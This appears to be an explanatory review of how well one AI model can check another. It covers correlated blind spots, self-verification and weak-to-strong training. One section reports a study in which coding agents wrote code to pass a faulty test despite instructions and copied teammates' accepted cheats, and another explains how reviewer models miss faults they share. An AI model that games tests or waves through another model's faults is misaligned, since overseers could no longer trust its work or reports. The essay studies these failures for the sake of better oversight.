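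Ghanem applies Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula to one model checking another. The two failure rates are the first model's chance of making a fault and the checker's chance of missing it. If these average 5 and 10 per cent across tasks, multiplying them gives an undetected fault in $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5$ per cent of tasks. The true figure in the example is 1.6 per cent, and the covariance between the two rates accounts for the other 1.1 points.

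*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this for six small models that can read images. The models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's mistakes were in general, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had written it. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own. The effect is presumably smaller for models that only share a teacher, since they are less closely related than a model is to itself.

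Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared closely and more distantly related models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They scored each checker by its gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right and the checker accepts 54 of those 60. If it also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers, 77 per cent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it instead accepts 32 of the wrong answers, the gain is 3 points.

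Gains were largest when the checker came from another model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own written solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. However, some of the pairs from different families may have been closely related, because the DeepSeek models in the study were presumably the small ones that DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama weights.

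Asking a strong reasoning model to check its own answer may add little, because such models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If an error remains in Qwen3's answer, Qwen3 has usually missed it once already.

Models can still find many of their own faults when asked to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written, each with a security flaw that a formal solver had proved, and recognised 70 as vulnerable. But the test included no secure programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

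A model that misses many errors in its own work doesn't always have a blind spot for them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models look for errors in answers to very hard maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worst on Gemini's answers, which suggests that Gemini's errors are hard for anyone to spot.

### Three ways the check can fail

Suppose one model schedules repairs for a landlord and a second model reviews the schedule.

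Two models can share a blind spot. For example, if both have learned the same outdated interval for gas safety inspections, the reviewer will find nothing wrong with the date the other model gives for the next inspection.

When the two models share values, the first puts tenants who write clear, polite messages ahead of other tenants. The reviewer could describe this accurately, but it approves because it also favours clear requests.

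When influence is the cause, the reviewer would have objected to the schedule if it had seen the schedule alone. It does not object because it also sees a record showing that the landlord accepted ten similar schedules.

Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to change one thing at a time. Giving the reviewer the current inspection rules would fix the blind spot but leave the preference for polite tenants. Instructing it to rank repairs by danger alone might fix that preference. Running the reviewer without the record would remove the record's influence.

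Shared blind spots have the most evidence. Besides the experiments on checkers, Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which made broadly the same coding errors. The evidence that shared values lead an overseeing model to allow bad conduct is indirect. Models express similar broad values, which makes such failures plausible, but models from different companies often disagree about whether an answer complies with OpenAI's rules, so they object to different things.

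### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows the clearest example of influence. Coding agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

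Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. When the honest agents said nothing, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12 per cent after three rounds.

This isn't evidence that shared lineage matters. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same weights, and so the same teachers, whether it saw an honest or a dishonest record, so its lineage can't explain why it cheated so much more after seeing the dishonest one. The effect also depended on what was in the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. If a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent for agents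 that had seen an empty record.

Lineage would matter if agents copied cheats more readily from related models than from unrelated ones, but Vaid did not test this. Cheating spread to every OpenAI model tested and to small Llama and Qwen models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

In one of the experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed code by other instances of itself and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. These cheats were probably easy to spot, since such code often names the test's inputs outright. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, and nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Catching a fault therefore may not stop it from spreading if other agents can read the rejected work.

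Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often teams of agents cheat in ordinary use.

### Why a different supervisor can teach more

Oversight can also mean training a model on another model's judgements. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger one learns from the labels. The larger model often becomes more accurate than its supervisor, which is useful if people or weaker models someday have to supervise models more capable than they are.

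Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects the result. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights with three students of 7 to 9 billion, making 12 pairs, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar the two models' mistakes were with CAPA, their chance-corrected measure.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
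| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also learned everything its supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The supervisors were "weak" only in size. They had already been fine-tuned on each task and were more accurate than the untrained students.

Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between student and supervisor, because a student far behind its supervisor has more to gain and also resembles it less. With that gap held fixed, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues caution that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar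 without making it less capable.

A breakdown of the test questions suggests how differences between the supervisor and the student help. The student trained by the supervisor correctly answered 42.2 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels would have got wrong. It had therefore learned something from the supervisor that correct labels alone had not taught it. It also correctly answered 71.9 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels would have got right, so it had not simply copied the supervisor's mistakes.

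In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why a student may avoid its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor identifies a car's brand from its body shape, and a student uses the logo. The supervisor misjudges certain shapes because it learned from a limited set of examples, some with wrong labels. Those mistakes are almost unrelated to logos, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many labels. If the student also used body shape, it could learn to misjudge the same shapes.

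Let $d_w$ and $d_s$ be the number of independent features that the supervisor and the student use, and $d_{sw}$ the overlap between them. If the supervisor learned from $n$ examples and labelled $N$ more for the student, the student's error from this noise is proportional to

$$\frac{d_{sw}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w-d_{sw}}{n}.$$

With $d_w = 40$, $d_s = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this comes to $0.4/n$ if the two models share no features and $10.3/n$ if the supervisor uses all ten of the student's. The supervisor's own error is proportional to $40/n$, so the student's error is lower in both cases, but far lower when the models use different features.

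Other theoretical work on simplified models also finds that differences between student and supervisor matter. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected gap in error between the two depends on how far their predictions differ. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn easy features from its supervisor while its own pretraining supplies harder ones that the supervisor can't learn.

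More labels help only with mistakes that look random to the student. If a common teacher gave the supervisor and the student the same wrong date, the supervisor's labels will keep repeating it, and adding more labels won't average it out.

### The case for some sameness

A checker that differs from the model it checks still has to understand that model's work. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of three checkers and could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers. Lu and colleagues found that more accurate models were better at checking other families' work, although not their own. Capable models from different companies also tend to share more mistakes, so a developer who wants a checker that can follow the argument may have to accept one that shares more mistakes with the model it checks.

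A checker with different knowledge can also raise false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT and Gemini models reviewed code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. An automatic classification attributed 187 of the reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer had apparently flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

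The reviewer and the model it reviews should share some values, such as disapproval of fraud. If both treat a gas leak as more urgent than a dripping tap, their agreement is a success, even if they learned that priority from the same teacher.

Agreement between the models doesn't rule out a shared preference for polite tenants. A developer could rewrite the same complaints in broken English and see whether the order changes. The gas leak should stay first, but if the other tenants move down the list, both models are responding to the quality of the English, which shouldn't matter. The developer could also ask the tenants whether they accept the reasons for the order. This outside test is more important because of affinity bias, a judge's tendency to overrate models that resemble it.

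### Where real difference comes from

Using different teachers is the change most directly aimed at the problem, but it has the least evidence. Fine-tuning copies of one base model on different teachers' answers makes their styles easy to tell apart. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether it also makes the copies better at catching each other's mistakes.

**Other base models.** Results on checkers from different families support this change, though such models usually have different teachers too. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of 150 planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64. But GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Of the 145 errors that could be compared, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than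 Claude reviewing its own work. Claude also planted the errors, so they weren't necessarily the kind it tends to overlook.

Starting a new session does little by itself to correct a model's errors. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer from the model that had written it and asked the question again, 79 per cent of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. Narrower questions worked better. When the old and new answers differed, the researchers asked about the smallest visible difference, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on, without revealing either answer. This overturned 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted and 12.1 per cent of the right ones. Looking up a source should help more when the shared mistake is factual, because the source doesn't depend on what either model learned.

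**Formal checks and tests.** A program that proves properties of code has no teacher model, so it can't share one with the model that wrote the code. Tools without a teacher can still miss faults. In *Broken by Default*, the widely used code scanner CodeQL found none of the 90 flaws that the formal solver had proved. Tests can also be wrong, as in Vaid's experiments, where only cheating code could pass. If a related model writes the tests, they may repeat the coding model's misunderstanding of the task. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures in their AI-written programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A formal check would approve code that follows a wrong specification.

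Physicians often give the correct diagnosis when a language model misses it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with physicians on 2,133 written cases, which the physicians had diagnosed without seeing the models' answers. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Across all cases, an individual physician listed it 51 per cent of the time, so cases that are hard for models tend to be hard for people as well. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes that a physician would catch.

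People lose some of this independence once they see the model's answer. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Human reviewers should therefore form their own view before they see the model's. They also need to decide whether the specification is the right one, which no formal check can do.
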